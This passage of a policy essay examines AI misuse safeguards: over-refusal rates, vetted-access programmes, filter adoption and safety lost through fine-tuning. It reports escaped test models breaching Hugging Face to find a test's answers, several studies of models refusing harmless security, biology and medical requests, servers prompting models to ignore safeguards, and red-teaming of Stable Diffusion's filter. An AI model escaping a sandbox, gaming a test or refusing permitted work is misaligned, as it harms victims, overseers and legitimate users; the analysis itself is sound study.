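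The Belfer Center paper makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack will happen. Similar predictions about cybercrime would also be useful, especially if police and security firms routinely recorded which model an attacker had used and whether anyone had altered it, when a seized computer or chat log makes it possible to tell.

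## When safeguards stop legitimate users

The worked example also used an invented figure for what good-faith users lose to wrongful refusals. Real evidence comes from a few incidents where a refusal delayed urgent work, and from tests that count how often models refuse harmless requests. The best-documented incident happened to the model library Hugging Face.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's servers on Saturday 11 July 2026. It used a malicious dataset to make the company's systems run the attacker's code, then collected credentials and spread to several internal clusters over the weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attack as the work of an autonomous AI system from start to finish.

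The security staff had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions to find out what the intruder had done, which credentials it had touched and which of its activity was a decoy. That would normally have taken days, so they gave the job to language models, starting with leading hosted ones. The requests were necessarily full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked them. The company wrote that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

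The staff then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours. Running it locally also kept the attacker's data and the credentials inside the company, which even a permissive hosted model could not have done.

Hugging Face disclosed all this on 16 July without knowing whose model had attacked it. OpenAI was investigating its own security breach and realised only on 20 July that the two were the same incident, according to the timeline in Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. The next day OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, both of which had escaped from a hacking test. The company had reduced their refusals and switched off its filters to find out how much they could do. The models had no direct internet access, but they got online by finding and exploiting a previously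 unknown flaw in the software that supplied the test environment with program packages. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

The case is therefore evidence both for and against safeguards. They hindered the victim, but the attackers were models whose developer had weakened their safeguards for a legitimate purpose.

Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines, but added that its account is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Others went further. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, who saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that open models let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission". His business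 depends on open models, and he has opposed restrictions on them before. In its disclosure, the company doesn't name the hosted models or say how long the delay lasted, so it is hard to judge how much the refusals hindered its work.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the education company Coursera, describes a milder case in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*. His team asked two coding tools, one running Claude Fable 5 and the other GPT-5.6 Sol, to look for security flaws in OpenWorker, the team's own open-source program. One stopped partway, and the other proposed switching to a less capable model. The team finished the review by using OpenWorker to run two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Ng doesn't report whether the less capable model would have been good enough, and his account also promotes OpenWorker. He does accept, in *when guardrails go wrong*, that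 models should refuse to help with clearly criminal acts.

### How often models refuse harmless requests

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 2,390 legitimate requests from an American competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. They refused 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software and 43.8% of requests for help with system hardening, which means closing off weaknesses before an attack. The paper counts vague advice as a refusal, so the rate of flat refusals must be lower. The models also date from 2024.

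Explaining the reason for a request didn't help the students. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition or the student's authority to do the work, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers deleted those mentions from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Tech Against Terrorism found that models complied more when a user claimed to be a researcher, but it compared those users with people who admitted a harmful purpose, whereas most of the students gave no reason at all.

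In biology, how often harmless requests are refused depends mostly on the model. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three protein-design requests. The task is the same within each set, but the target changes from a harmless human protein to one from a dangerous germ, and then to a toxin or a protein from a still more tightly controlled organism. One harmless request asked for a protein that binds to EGFR, a common target of cancer drugs. Across 19 models, 20.0% of harmless requests were refused, but 13 of the models refused 6% or less. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5%, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% and GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%.

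Models that refused more harmless requests did not always refuse more of the riskiest ones. Claude Opus 4.5 refused every request in the riskiest group and 32.9% of the harmless ones. Two versions later, Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless requests, though the refusal rate for the riskiest could not rise any further. Grok 4.20 refused 81.7% of the riskiest requests and only 3.0% of the harmless ones. Dividing the refusal rate for the riskiest requests by the rate for harmless ones gives about 27 for Grok 4.20 and 1.3 for Opus 4.7. This only roughly approximates Anderljung and Hazell's targetedness ratio, because even the riskiest requests came with a legitimate research purpose. Grok 4.20 and Opus 4.7 both refused all 15 requests in a separate set written to be plainly harmful.

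The highest refusal rates come from medicine. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) found that Fable 5 refused 17.4% of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and 99.4% of 1,122 requests to suggest a diagnosis for a patient with a rare disease. When the researchers reworded the refused rare-disease requests more neutrally, Fable 5 answered only 9.3% of them. GPT-5 and two earlier Claude models refused almost none of the exam questions or diagnosis requests. Most of the refused exam questions were about basic science, such as physiology, so Anthropic's filter for dangerous biology is a likely cause, but the researchers could not confirm this. They also asked each question only once.

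Other medical tests found very few refusals, even from the same model. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), Fable 5 refused three of 610 conversations about mental health, Claude Opus 5 refused ten, and the other 18 models refused none. *HealMed* (2026) tested four hosted models on medical questions in nine languages. The highest overall refusal rate was 0.44%, although GPT-4o refused 2% of the questions in Zulu.

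| Test | Harmless requests | Models | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Campbell and colleagues | 2,390 from a security competition | 3 | 12.2% |
| Weidener and colleagues | 47 on protein design, five tries each | 19 | 20.0% |
| Okonkwo and colleagues | 1,273 medical exam questions | Fable 5 | 17.4% |
| Okonkwo and colleagues | 1,122 rare-disease cases | Fable 5 | 99.4% |
| *HealthBench-Psych* | 610 mental-health conversations | 20 | 0–1.6% |
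| *HealMed* | 400 medical questions in each of nine languages | 4 | 0–0.44% |

None of these tests samples ordinary traffic, so their rates can't simply replace the invented loss in the worked example. But they suggest that the loss is concentrated among people whose legitimate work resembles carrying out an attack or developing a biological weapon. A model that refuses fewer harmless requests is not necessarily less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models as the controller of a health-care robot. The models refused 11.9% of harmless instructions on average, and those that refused more of them were not noticeably better at refusing harmful ones.

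Counting refusals misses answers that leave out what the user needs. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) presented models with matched medical cases, once as a patient's question and once as a doctor's. In one case, a patient had no doctor willing to prescribe more of a sedative that can cause seizures if stopped suddenly, and had ten days' supply left. Claude Opus warned the patient about the risk and suggested ways to get an emergency prescription, but never gave a schedule for reducing the dose. When a psychiatrist asked about the same case, it gave one every time. Across five models, answers to patients scored an average of 0.38 points worse than answers to doctors on a 0-to-4 scale of harm by omission.

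That result should be interpreted cautiously because Gringras chose cases in which caution and good medicine were likely to conflict, and Claude Opus did the main scoring, including of its own answers. When a different model did the scoring, the average gap was 0.22, and the gap for Claude Opus was only 0.06. It is also debatable whether the patient should have been given the schedule, since ten days is too short to come off that dose safely.

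### What people want unrestricted models for

Testing is the best-documented use, since government institutes such as CAISI and developers such as OpenAI both do it. The test that ended at Hugging Face shows that an unrestricted model can be unsafe to run even for a good purpose. Most such testing needs a developer's cooperation or an ordinary open-weight model, though Sokhansanj and Tech Against Terrorism also tested copies with the safeguards removed.

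The paid chat services that Lin and colleagues found are good evidence of demand for adult material and fiction, but not of how much of that demand is legitimate. A novelist may have a lawful reason to ask for a convincing murderer character or a sex scene. Nobody has counted how many novelists use models with their safeguards removed, or how often ordinary models refuse novelists' requests.

Content moderators might also want a model that will label and discuss threats, slurs and extremist propaganda. Police trainers might want one that will play a fraudster or a child groomer so that officers can practise. Both uses are plausible, but there is little public evidence of how many moderators or police forces use such models, or of whether a normal model with clear instructions would be enough.

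### Vetted access

OpenAI and Anthropic mainly reply that defenders who need fewer refusals can prove who they are. In OpenAI's example, the request was for a working demonstration of a known flaw in web software. The default GPT-5.5 flagged the chat or offered safer alternatives, while the version for vetted users wrote the demonstration.

OpenAI's programme is called Daybreak. Anthropic started in April with a small group of organisations, announced wider access in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), and then set out its current rules in *Cyber Verification Program*.

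| Tier | Main uses | Open to individuals? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking flaws | Yes |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Authorised attacks on one's own systems, research on flaws | No |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Much the same as Blue | Yes |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, building attack tools | No |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids | No |

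Independent researchers can get only the lower tiers of access. To qualify at OpenAI, they need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. Even then they face the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, because OpenAI reduces that model's refusals only for organisations with Red access. Anthropic gives individual users more access, because its lowest tier includes its Mythos models.

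Small teams can apply for more access than individuals can, but they must submit more paperwork. A testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof can get Red Team Access if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can document recent work. It must also run background checks and control its staff's devices. Approval covers only the firm's own systems, so the firm needs separate permission from Anthropic to use the model on clients' systems, which is presumably most of its work. OpenAI doesn't allow Daybreak in customer-facing work and refers firms that do such work to a partner programme.

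Neither company's published rules contain a general ban on foreign nationals, but location can affect access. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed reasons for turning an organisation down, including its legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities or compel access to them. Anthropic is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and it reviews Specialized Access applications with the US government. Forlini reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after hearing that someone had got around Fable's safeguards.

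Some complaints come from people who appear to qualify. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher whom Anthropic had approved instantly describes passing OpenAI's identity check and still being rejected. An applicant in Saudi Arabia, which OpenAI lists as supported, reports about ten failed attempts in *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user lost access through a technical fault and then failed the new check. These are posts on a support forum, where satisfied users have little reason to write, so they don't measure how common the problem is. But OpenAI has confirmed that its own error removed access from some individuals, who had to reapply with no guarantee of regaining it.

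Vetting also takes time. Anthropic aims to answer Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though Red Team answers were taking longer because of demand. An attack can be over by then. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme only after Hugging Face had been attacked. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a study of that incident, tells security chiefs in an article for the training company SANS that "an exception process is not a fallback". He advises them to test an open-weight model beforehand.

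A company could avoid much of the delay by getting approval in advance, but both providers warn that approved users will still meet some blocks. Anthropic also normally requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, though it plans to let eligible organisations store the data themselves. These programmes are for security work, and Anthropic states that its biology safeguards still apply in every tier, so approval wouldn't help someone designing a cancer drug.

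*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging the request instead of the person. A developer would weigh how much the answer could contribute to an attack, and how much damage the attack might do, against the answer's value to defenders and how often legitimate users ask for it. This could help people who can't pass a background check. But a defender and an attacker sometimes need the same answer, and then only information about the user can tell them apart.

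### Where refused users go

The two clearest cases of wrongful refusals pushing good-faith users towards more lightly protected models are Hugging Face and Ng's team, and both accounts come from people with a stake in open weights. Both teams switched to ordinary open-weight models, and neither reports using one with its safeguards removed. Ng adds that several security officers have told him they are frustrated with refusals, but he doesn't say what they did about it. None of the studies of refusal rates tracked what users did after a refusal.

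For many people, the easiest alternative is probably another hosted model. A biologist whom Opus 4.7 refused to help could have tried Amazon Nova Pro, which refused none of the harmless requests in Weidener and colleagues' test. But switching to Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, could have made things worse.

When users can easily switch to another model, a wrongful refusal does less harm, because they lose some time instead of the whole answer. But misusers can switch too, so the safeguard prevents less misuse. Amazon Nova Pro also answered about nine in ten of the plainly harmful requests.

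Stripped models make the most sense for people whose requests nearly every mainstream model refuses, such as writers of explicit fiction, or security testers who need attack code and can't get vetted. No one knows how many such people there are, because download counts don't record people's reasons. Surveying people about what they tried before downloading a stripped model, and why it didn't work, would be more useful than another count.

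## Whether developers add safety tools that are free and easy to install

Developers can get filters and other safety tools for open-weight models for free, but the available evidence suggests that only a minority use them. This evidence comes from download counts, server scans and company surveys, which measure adoption only indirectly. Nobody has directly measured what share of good-faith users keep or install a safeguard.

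### The tools and what installing them takes

A safety tool is a ready-made safeguard that developers can add to their systems. One common kind is a filter model, a language model trained to classify text instead of answering it. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* describes one with 12 billion weights. A developer sends the filter the user's request, the main model's reply or both, and it labels the text safe or unsafe. For unsafe text, it also lists which of 14 categories apply, such as violent crime or self-harm. The developer's own program then blocks the message or lets it through.

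*OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes IBM's competing product, reports that Google's ShieldGemma does a similar job for harassment, hate speech and violence. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* describes a filter with no fixed categories. The developer writes a policy, and the model reasons about whether a text breaks it. OpenAI is a partner in a community run by the non-profit ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), where people who do safety work for online services try out open models. OpenAI has promised to use their feedback in later releases.

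Some toolkits combine several checks. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails lets developers write rules for what a chatbot may discuss and attach detectors for personal data or invented facts. Guardrails AI checks whether an answer has the right form and content, and can repair it. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) points out that such toolkits mostly check single inputs and outputs, which makes them weaker against harm that builds up over many steps. Many of their checks are also unrelated to misuse. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, describes NeMo Guardrails as a way to keep a model from starting on undesirable topics. A shop that reports having guardrails could therefore be using them only to keep its chatbot from discussing politics.

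A programmer can install most of these tools quickly. To use Llama Guard 4, a developer logs in to Hugging Face, gives a full legal name, date of birth and organisation, accepts Meta's licence and adapts a short piece of example code. OpenAI's filter has a more permissive licence. Mozilla.ai publishes free software that lets developers call several filter models in much the same way, though its guide *Llama Guard* notes that users still need Meta's permission to download that model.

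Deciding what to block probably takes longer than installing a filter. Llama Guard 4 counts specialised medical, legal and financial advice as one hazard and erotica as another. A developer building a note-writing tool for a hospital or an assistant for a novelist would have to ignore one of those categories for the product to be useful. OpenAI's filter avoids this problem, but someone has to write and test its policy.

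### What a filter costs to run

Llama Guard 4 fits on a single graphics processor, but not a small one, because its 12 billion weights take up about 24 gigabytes in the format Meta's example uses. Many self-hosted models need much less memory. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a scan of model servers that people run themselves, found that the most common size was 8 to 14 billion weights and that most of the models were compressed to about 4 bits per weight. A model with 8 billion weights then takes up about 4 gigabytes. Unless the owner compressed Llama Guard 4 too, it would need about six times as much memory as the model it guarded.

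The smaller version of OpenAI's filter needs at least 12 gigabytes, according to LM Studio's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*. The larger version needs an H100, a data-centre chip. Mozilla.ai's guide *gpt-oss-safeguard* calls the smaller one the practical default. Some filters for narrower jobs are much lighter. IBM's detector for hateful and abusive language has 125 million weights and can run on an ordinary processor.

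Filters also slow down answers. IBM runs its small detectors in parallel, so the user waits only for the slowest one, which takes about half a millisecond on a short prompt, according to DeLuca and colleagues. A filter model with billions of weights presumably takes much longer, and the delay matters most for an agent that calls a model hundreds of times.

Errors may put developers off more than the delay does. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch with Guardrails*, compared five filtering products and found that stronger security often made a system less useful. They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the five. In Meta's own tests, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of unsafe English answers and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones. If a correct block does as much good as a mistaken one does harm, a filter with those rates is worth using only when there is more than about one unsafe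 answer for every six safe ones. The error rate in ordinary traffic is probably lower, since test sets tend to include difficult cases. Across seven other languages, Llama Guard 4 caught an average of 43% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 3% of safe ones.

Even a very accurate filter raises mostly false alarms when real cases are rare. IBM tested its self-harm detector on text that volunteers submitted to InstructLab, an open project for improving language models. On one type of text, the detector found every real case and wrongly flagged only 0.24% of the rest, yet about five in eight of its alerts were false. That is tolerable if a person checks each alert, as InstructLab's staff do, but a small firm whose filter blocks messages automatically would annoy its customers by blocking harmless ones.

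### Downloads of filters and of the models they could protect

Hugging Face shows how often people downloaded each model in the previous month. The figures below come from different dates, so small differences between them mean little.

| Model | Purpose | Downloads in a month | Date of figure |
|---|---|---:|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | General use | 3,626,226 | September 2025 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General use | 4,624,125 | March 2026 |
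| Llama Guard 4 12B | Filter | 76,428 | May 2026 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Filter | 59,013 | June 2026 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Filter | 5,595 | August 2026 |

The higher figure in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* (2025) is about 72 times the combined total for the two gpt-oss-safeguard filters. Including gpt-oss-20b, the smaller general model, would widen the gap.

The share of users who have a filter could be higher or lower than one in 72. A company can protect ten models with one copy of a filter, or protect gpt-oss-120b with Llama Guard or a paid filtering service. Some people who download a filter have no model to protect, because OpenAI also recommends its filters for labelling posts on websites. Many people who download gpt-oss-120b run it only for themselves, where a filter would do little for them, so the ratio might be low even if every public service built on the model had a filter.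 Still, the figures make it very unlikely that people routinely download a filter along with the model.

Downloads through LM Studio, a program for running models on one's own computer, indicate uptake among home users. Its copy of the smaller OpenAI filter had 5,000 downloads by April 2026 and 8,200 by August, according to LM Studio's count, an increase of about 800 a month. One would expect slow uptake at home, and it is a poor guide to what businesses do.

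A count of the applications that use each filter would be a better measure. Hugging Face lists the demonstration apps that use a model, but it shows exactly 100 for Llama Guard 4, gpt-oss-120b and the old Stable Diffusion filter, which looks like a display limit.

### Public code and exposed servers

Researchers have counted applications that use or recommend a stripped model, but not those that add a filter. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched GitHub for the names of stripped models, related topics and known uploaders. Out of 44,705 candidate repositories, it identified 1,643 applications that integrate, recommend or default to such a model. Lin and colleagues found only 229, but the two searches differed, and the newer study counts applications that only recommend a stripped model.

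The 1,643 applications are about 4% of the candidates, but the share among all AI applications must be far smaller, because the search targeted references to stripped models. Their developers' motives also vary, and the count does not distinguish a fraud tool from a program for writing fiction. Someone could search the same site for code that loads Llama Guard or NeMo Guardrails and check whether the filter is enabled in the finished application. Casper and colleagues describe research on safety tooling for open-weight models as limited, and this seems to be one of the easier gaps to fill.

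The InstructLab project provides a rare public record of a filter in use. IBM set up its detectors as a bot that checked each contribution for abuse, private information and other breaches of the project's rules. When DeLuca and colleagues wrote their account, the bot had checked more than 1,200 contributions, and staff had confirmed potential violations in 8.25% of them, or about 100. The project had a clear reason to use the bot, because without it a team of around ten people would have had to find these problems unaided. The case shows that a free tool can be useful, but because IBM owned the filter and co-ran the project, it doesn't show that outsiders would choose it.

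SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, worked with the internet-scanning company Censys to search for computers running Ollama, a popular program for using open-weight models. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on. Over 293 days, they found 175,108 servers in 130 countries that accepted requests from the internet.

At least 201 of these servers, about 0.1% of the total, used a standard prompt that told the model to ignore its safeguards. The true share is higher by an unknown amount, because the researchers could see only some of the prompts and counted only standard wording. The news report carried by LexisNexis gives the number as "hundreds of instances". It quotes SentinelOne's Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, who compares this unmonitored capacity to an iceberg, with some of the use legitimate and some "obviously criminal".

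The other 99.9% of servers did not necessarily keep their safeguards. A server may run a stripped model, which needs no special prompt, and a server with an ordinary model usually has only the model's built-in refusals. SentinelLABS did not report how many had an external filter. The sample is also unusual because it includes only servers that their owners had exposed to strangers, often presumably by mistake, so it leaves out more careful owners. The scan recorded which models each server held, so a similar scan could count how many held a filter model beside the main one, though it would miss filters that run on another machine.

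### What companies say they run

Several surveys have asked companies about AI security. They give very different figures for what sounds like the same thing.

| Survey | What it counted | Share of organisations |
|---|---|---:|
| SandboxAQ, 2025, reported by BetaNews | A comprehensive security strategy designed for AI | 6% |
| Netskope, 2026 | Enforcement of security and policy in real time | 7% |
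| Report covered by TechInformed, 2026 | Input checks, output filters and similar controls, broadly deployed across AI applications | 17% |
| Darktrace, 2026 | Prompt filtering or other input and output controls | 34% |

Much of the spread in these figures comes from how the survey questions were worded. A company with a filter on one chatbot could answer yes to Darktrace's *The Attack Surface*, but not to the survey that TechInformed covered, which asked about broad deployment. The 6% in BetaNews' *Just six percent of CISOs have AI protection in place* (2025) is based on a stricter measure still. SandboxAQ surveyed more than 100 senior security leaders in the United States and Europe, and 79% of their organisations already used AI in production. In Netskope (2026), 73% of organisations had deployed AI tools.

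The Darktrace result is the most useful because it includes the other controls organisations could choose. Sixty per cent of organisations controlled which employees could use AI tools, and 54% had software to prevent data leaks, both of which protect the company itself. Fewer filtered what went into or came out of a model, and many of those filters may also be there to catch confidential data. This fits the expectation that firms pay first for protection against their own losses, though Darktrace did not ask why they chose each control.

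All four figures come from or through companies that sell security products and benefit when customers feel unprotected. More importantly, the surveys cover AI use in general. Most respondents probably use hosted models at least partly, so their provider already filters for misuse. The surveys don't separate the firms that run open-weight models for the public, for which an added filter matters most. Managers' answers may also differ from what their programmers have switched on.

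Observed data also has problems. Orca Security's *2026 State of AI Security Report* states that more than half of organisations building with AI have deployed agent frameworks "with cloud permissions and without guardrails". (An agent framework is software that lets a model take actions, such as reading files or sending messages.) But the Cloud Security Alliance's account of the data gives 56% as the share of organisations that run agent frameworks in production, which doesn't establish how many of them lack guardrails. A scan of cloud accounts could also easily miss a filter inside an application's own code.

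People who have a safeguard may also not use it properly. Many agents ask a person for permission before they act. Mozilla found in its 2026 report on open-source AI that users approve these requests by default up to 93% of the time. Most requests are harmless, so some of those approvals must be correct, but at that rate people are probably not reading the requests closely.

### Stable Diffusion's safety filter

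The filter in the image generator Stable Diffusion is the best early case of a removable safeguard that was on by default. The developers added it to the code three days before Stability AI released the model publicly on 22 August 2022.

Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out how the filter worked. A second model turned each finished image into a list of numbers representing its content. The filter compared this list with 17 others, each representing a forbidden concept, and blacked out the image if its list was too close to any of them. The filter became stricter if the image matched any of three further concepts, all depictions of children. The developers had published the lists of numbers but not the words behind them, to spare users the explicit terms. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 forbidden concepts exactly and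 found near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 concerned sex or nudity, so the filter did nothing about violence or gore.

The filter also made strange mistakes. When the researchers asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of 15 harmless images. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz or an unnamed man or woman. Developers had little information to help them understand such errors. Much of the filter's official description, Ozoani's *stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, consists of the phrase "More information needed".

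There are only scattered accounts of why people turned the filter off. In *anyway to turn off the NSFW filter?*, a user called muffinzetta complained that it had blocked one of the application's own example prompts. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023), a study on making image generators produce less inappropriate material, did not use the filter because of its high rate of false alarms. Even these safety researchers chose to work without it, though they still considered it suitable for warning users and for keeping explicit images off their screens.

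Others objected to filters on principle and would not keep even a perfect one. The Decoder quotes a moderator of Unstable Diffusion, an online community for explicit AI art, who argued that nobody restricts what an artist's brush can draw.

A discussion among students of the fast.ai programming course, *Lesson 9 official topic*, shows a more careful attitude. Someone posted that the software now had a simpler way to disable the filter, but asked students to do so only for experiments and research, never in anything public-facing, and warned that they might otherwise breach the licence. Eighteen people liked the post. The advice separates private from public use, as one would expect good-faith users to do, but this is one thread, and nobody checked what the students did later.

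Nobody seems to have counted how many Stable Diffusion users kept the safety filter. Companies that built public websites on the model had good reasons to leave it on, while hobbyists had few. The filter clearly didn't stop the worst misusers. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

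Stability AI tried a more durable safeguard that November, when it removed adult images from the training data of version 2. Emad Mostaque, its founder, said the company had to choose between a model that could depict children and one that could make pornography. He pointed out that people could still retrain the new version on explicit images. Most apparently used other versions instead. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) searched for three terms related to nudity and found more than 179,000 results for version 1 models and 300,000 for the later SDXL, but only 128 for version 2.

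Filtering the training data is probably not the whole reason. Fortune (2022) reported that version 2 also made it harder to depict celebrities or imitate particular artists, which annoyed users with no interest in nudity. If version 2 was unpopular in general, any search term would have returned fewer results for it. Still, the difference is so large that the missing data must have mattered. Most people who wanted explicit images seem to have used a version that already made them.

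### Licences and risk sections

Some voluntary measures require almost no money or effort. A developer who publishes a model can choose a licence that forbids harmful uses, or add a few paragraphs about risks to the model's description.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models with fully open licences make up a shrinking share of Hugging Face downloads, and that models with acceptable-use policies have gained most of the share they lost. This mainly reflects decisions by the developers of popular models, since people who download a model get whatever licence comes with it. Llama Guard 4's licence requires users to follow Meta's acceptable-use policy and lets Meta end the agreement if they don't, but Meta can't see what someone does on a private computer. The fast.ai post suggests that such terms influence some honest users, but there is no comparable evidence that they influence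 anyone else.

Downstream developers often skip even documentation. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 models on Hugging Face in which only 32% specified a licence, 18% gave information about bias and 14% disclosed their training data. Another study it cites found that fewer than 10% of models had any ethical information. These percentages give an abandoned student project as much weight as a model with millions of downloads. They probably understate how much documentation a typical user sees, because developers of popular models have more reason to document them well.

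A developer who writes a fuller description hasn't necessarily done anything about the risks. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* cites a 2024 survey of how open-source projects document ethical concerns, which found that the safeguards they implemented were often shallow and inconsistent. If most developers leave out a paragraph that takes ten minutes to write, they won't add a filter that needs testing and upkeep just because it is free and easy to install. Some may not think of it, and others may see no risk in their model.

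### Losing safeguards by accident

Some good-faith users lose a safeguard without deciding to remove it. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews several experiments in which this happened. In one, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of harmless instructions. Both models then gave more harmful answers on average. In another, fine-tuning the same Llama model on primary-school maths problems weakened its safety training.

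These models are old, and some fine-tuning methods do less damage than others. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), a more recent study, looked at models that people had published. It started from small open-weight models on Hugging Face, with 1 to 2 billion weights each, and picked typically three or four altered versions of each, made for tasks such as coding and cybersecurity. It treats the loss of safety as a supply-chain problem. An organisation that reuses someone else's fine-tuned model often doesn't know exactly how it was made, and has to decide whether to deploy, reject or repair it.

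The study can't show how common accidental loss is, because its models were picked by hand and include some whose refusals were deliberately removed. The sample was also chosen to include models with and without safety notes, so it shows that some users get a warning and others don't, but not in what proportion. The general figures on documentation suggest that warnings are uncommon.

A user could find the problem by testing, but few organisations seem to test routinely. In the survey that TechInformed covered, 56% had no formal security testing for their generative AI applications or tested only on an ad hoc basis. SandboxAQ found that 28% had carried out a full security assessment specific to AI. Neither survey measured how many companies compare a model's refusals before and after fine-tuning, which would reveal this loss, but the share is presumably even smaller.

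A firm whose fine-tuning has weakened a model's safeguards can mix examples of good refusals into its training data or start again from a different copy of the model. *Safety Direction Adapter* proposes a patch that restores safety to a finished model without further training. An external filter also helps, because fine-tuning the main model doesn't change the filter. There is no good evidence on how many firms use any of these remedies. A low rate of use would be little evidence of firms' attitudes to safeguards, because they might be quite willing to fix the problem if someone told them about it, unlike the Stable Diffusion users who turned off a filter that irritated them.

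### Measuring adoption directly

To measure adoption among good-faith users, researchers could use code sites and app directories to draw a random sample of public services built on open-weight models, excluding those that advertise harmful uses. They would need a separate sample of people who run models privately, because a filter offers those people little. Recruiting respondents should be feasible, since McKinsey and two partner foundations surveyed more than 700 technology leaders and senior developers in 41 countries for *Open source technology in the age of AI*.

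The researchers should then check what each service runs. With the owners' permission, they could read the code and settings, and send the service a fixed set of harmful and harmless requests. Asking the owners beforehand what they run would show how far stated use exceeds real use. The researchers could also ask owners without a filter whether they had heard of one, tried one or rejected one, and whether they decided against it because of memory use, delay or wrongful refusals.

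An experiment could test whether people go without safety filters because installing them takes effort or because they aren't interested. A company such as LM Studio could randomly give users a filter that installs with one click, the usual installation instructions, or a filter that is already on. After three months, the researchers would count how many users in each group still had the filter running. They would also have to record how often it blocked harmless requests, since someone who removes a filter that blocks a tenth of their harmless requests isn't necessarily indifferent to safety.

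To study accidental loss of safeguards, researchers could test models before and after their owners fine-tuned them, then give a random half of the owners the results and a ready-made repair. If most of these owners repaired their models and hardly any of the others did, the main obstacle would be that owners don't know their model has changed.

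## What cost and default settings did for the uptake of other protective software

No one has yet run such an experiment, so the closest evidence comes from other protective software that became free, automatic or compulsory. Website encryption, a safer file format for model weights and two-step login each went through at least one of these changes, and researchers or the companies involved measured some of the results.

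### Encrypted websites

When a web address begins with "https", the browser encrypts the connection and checks that it has reached the right site. For this to work, the site's owner needs a certificate, a digital document in which a trusted supplier confirms that the owner controls the address. In 2015 the five largest suppliers charged an average of $178 for a basic one-year certificate, according to *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019). Administrators often took more than an hour to install a certificate, and had to repeat the work about once a year.

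Let's Encrypt, a non-profit supplier, opened to the public in December 2015. Its certificates are free, and software can obtain, install and renew them automatically. Another supplier, StartCom, had given away certificates for non-commercial use since 2011, but nobody had combined free certificates with full automation.

Encryption then spread quickly. It covered 30–45% of page loads in Chrome in 2015 and 95–99% around 2020, according to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025). ISRG (2025), the organisation behind Let's Encrypt, gives lower worldwide figures for Firefox, where the share rose from less than 30% to about 80% in roughly five years. Neither figure has changed much since.

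Free certificates can't directly explain most of that rise, because big sites receive most of the traffic and mostly got their certificates elsewhere. In September 2019, Let's Encrypt's certificates secured only 3.7% of new encrypted connections in a test version of Firefox, even though they covered more than half of the encrypted web addresses that Aas and colleagues counted that January. Free certificates made the most difference to the many small sites.

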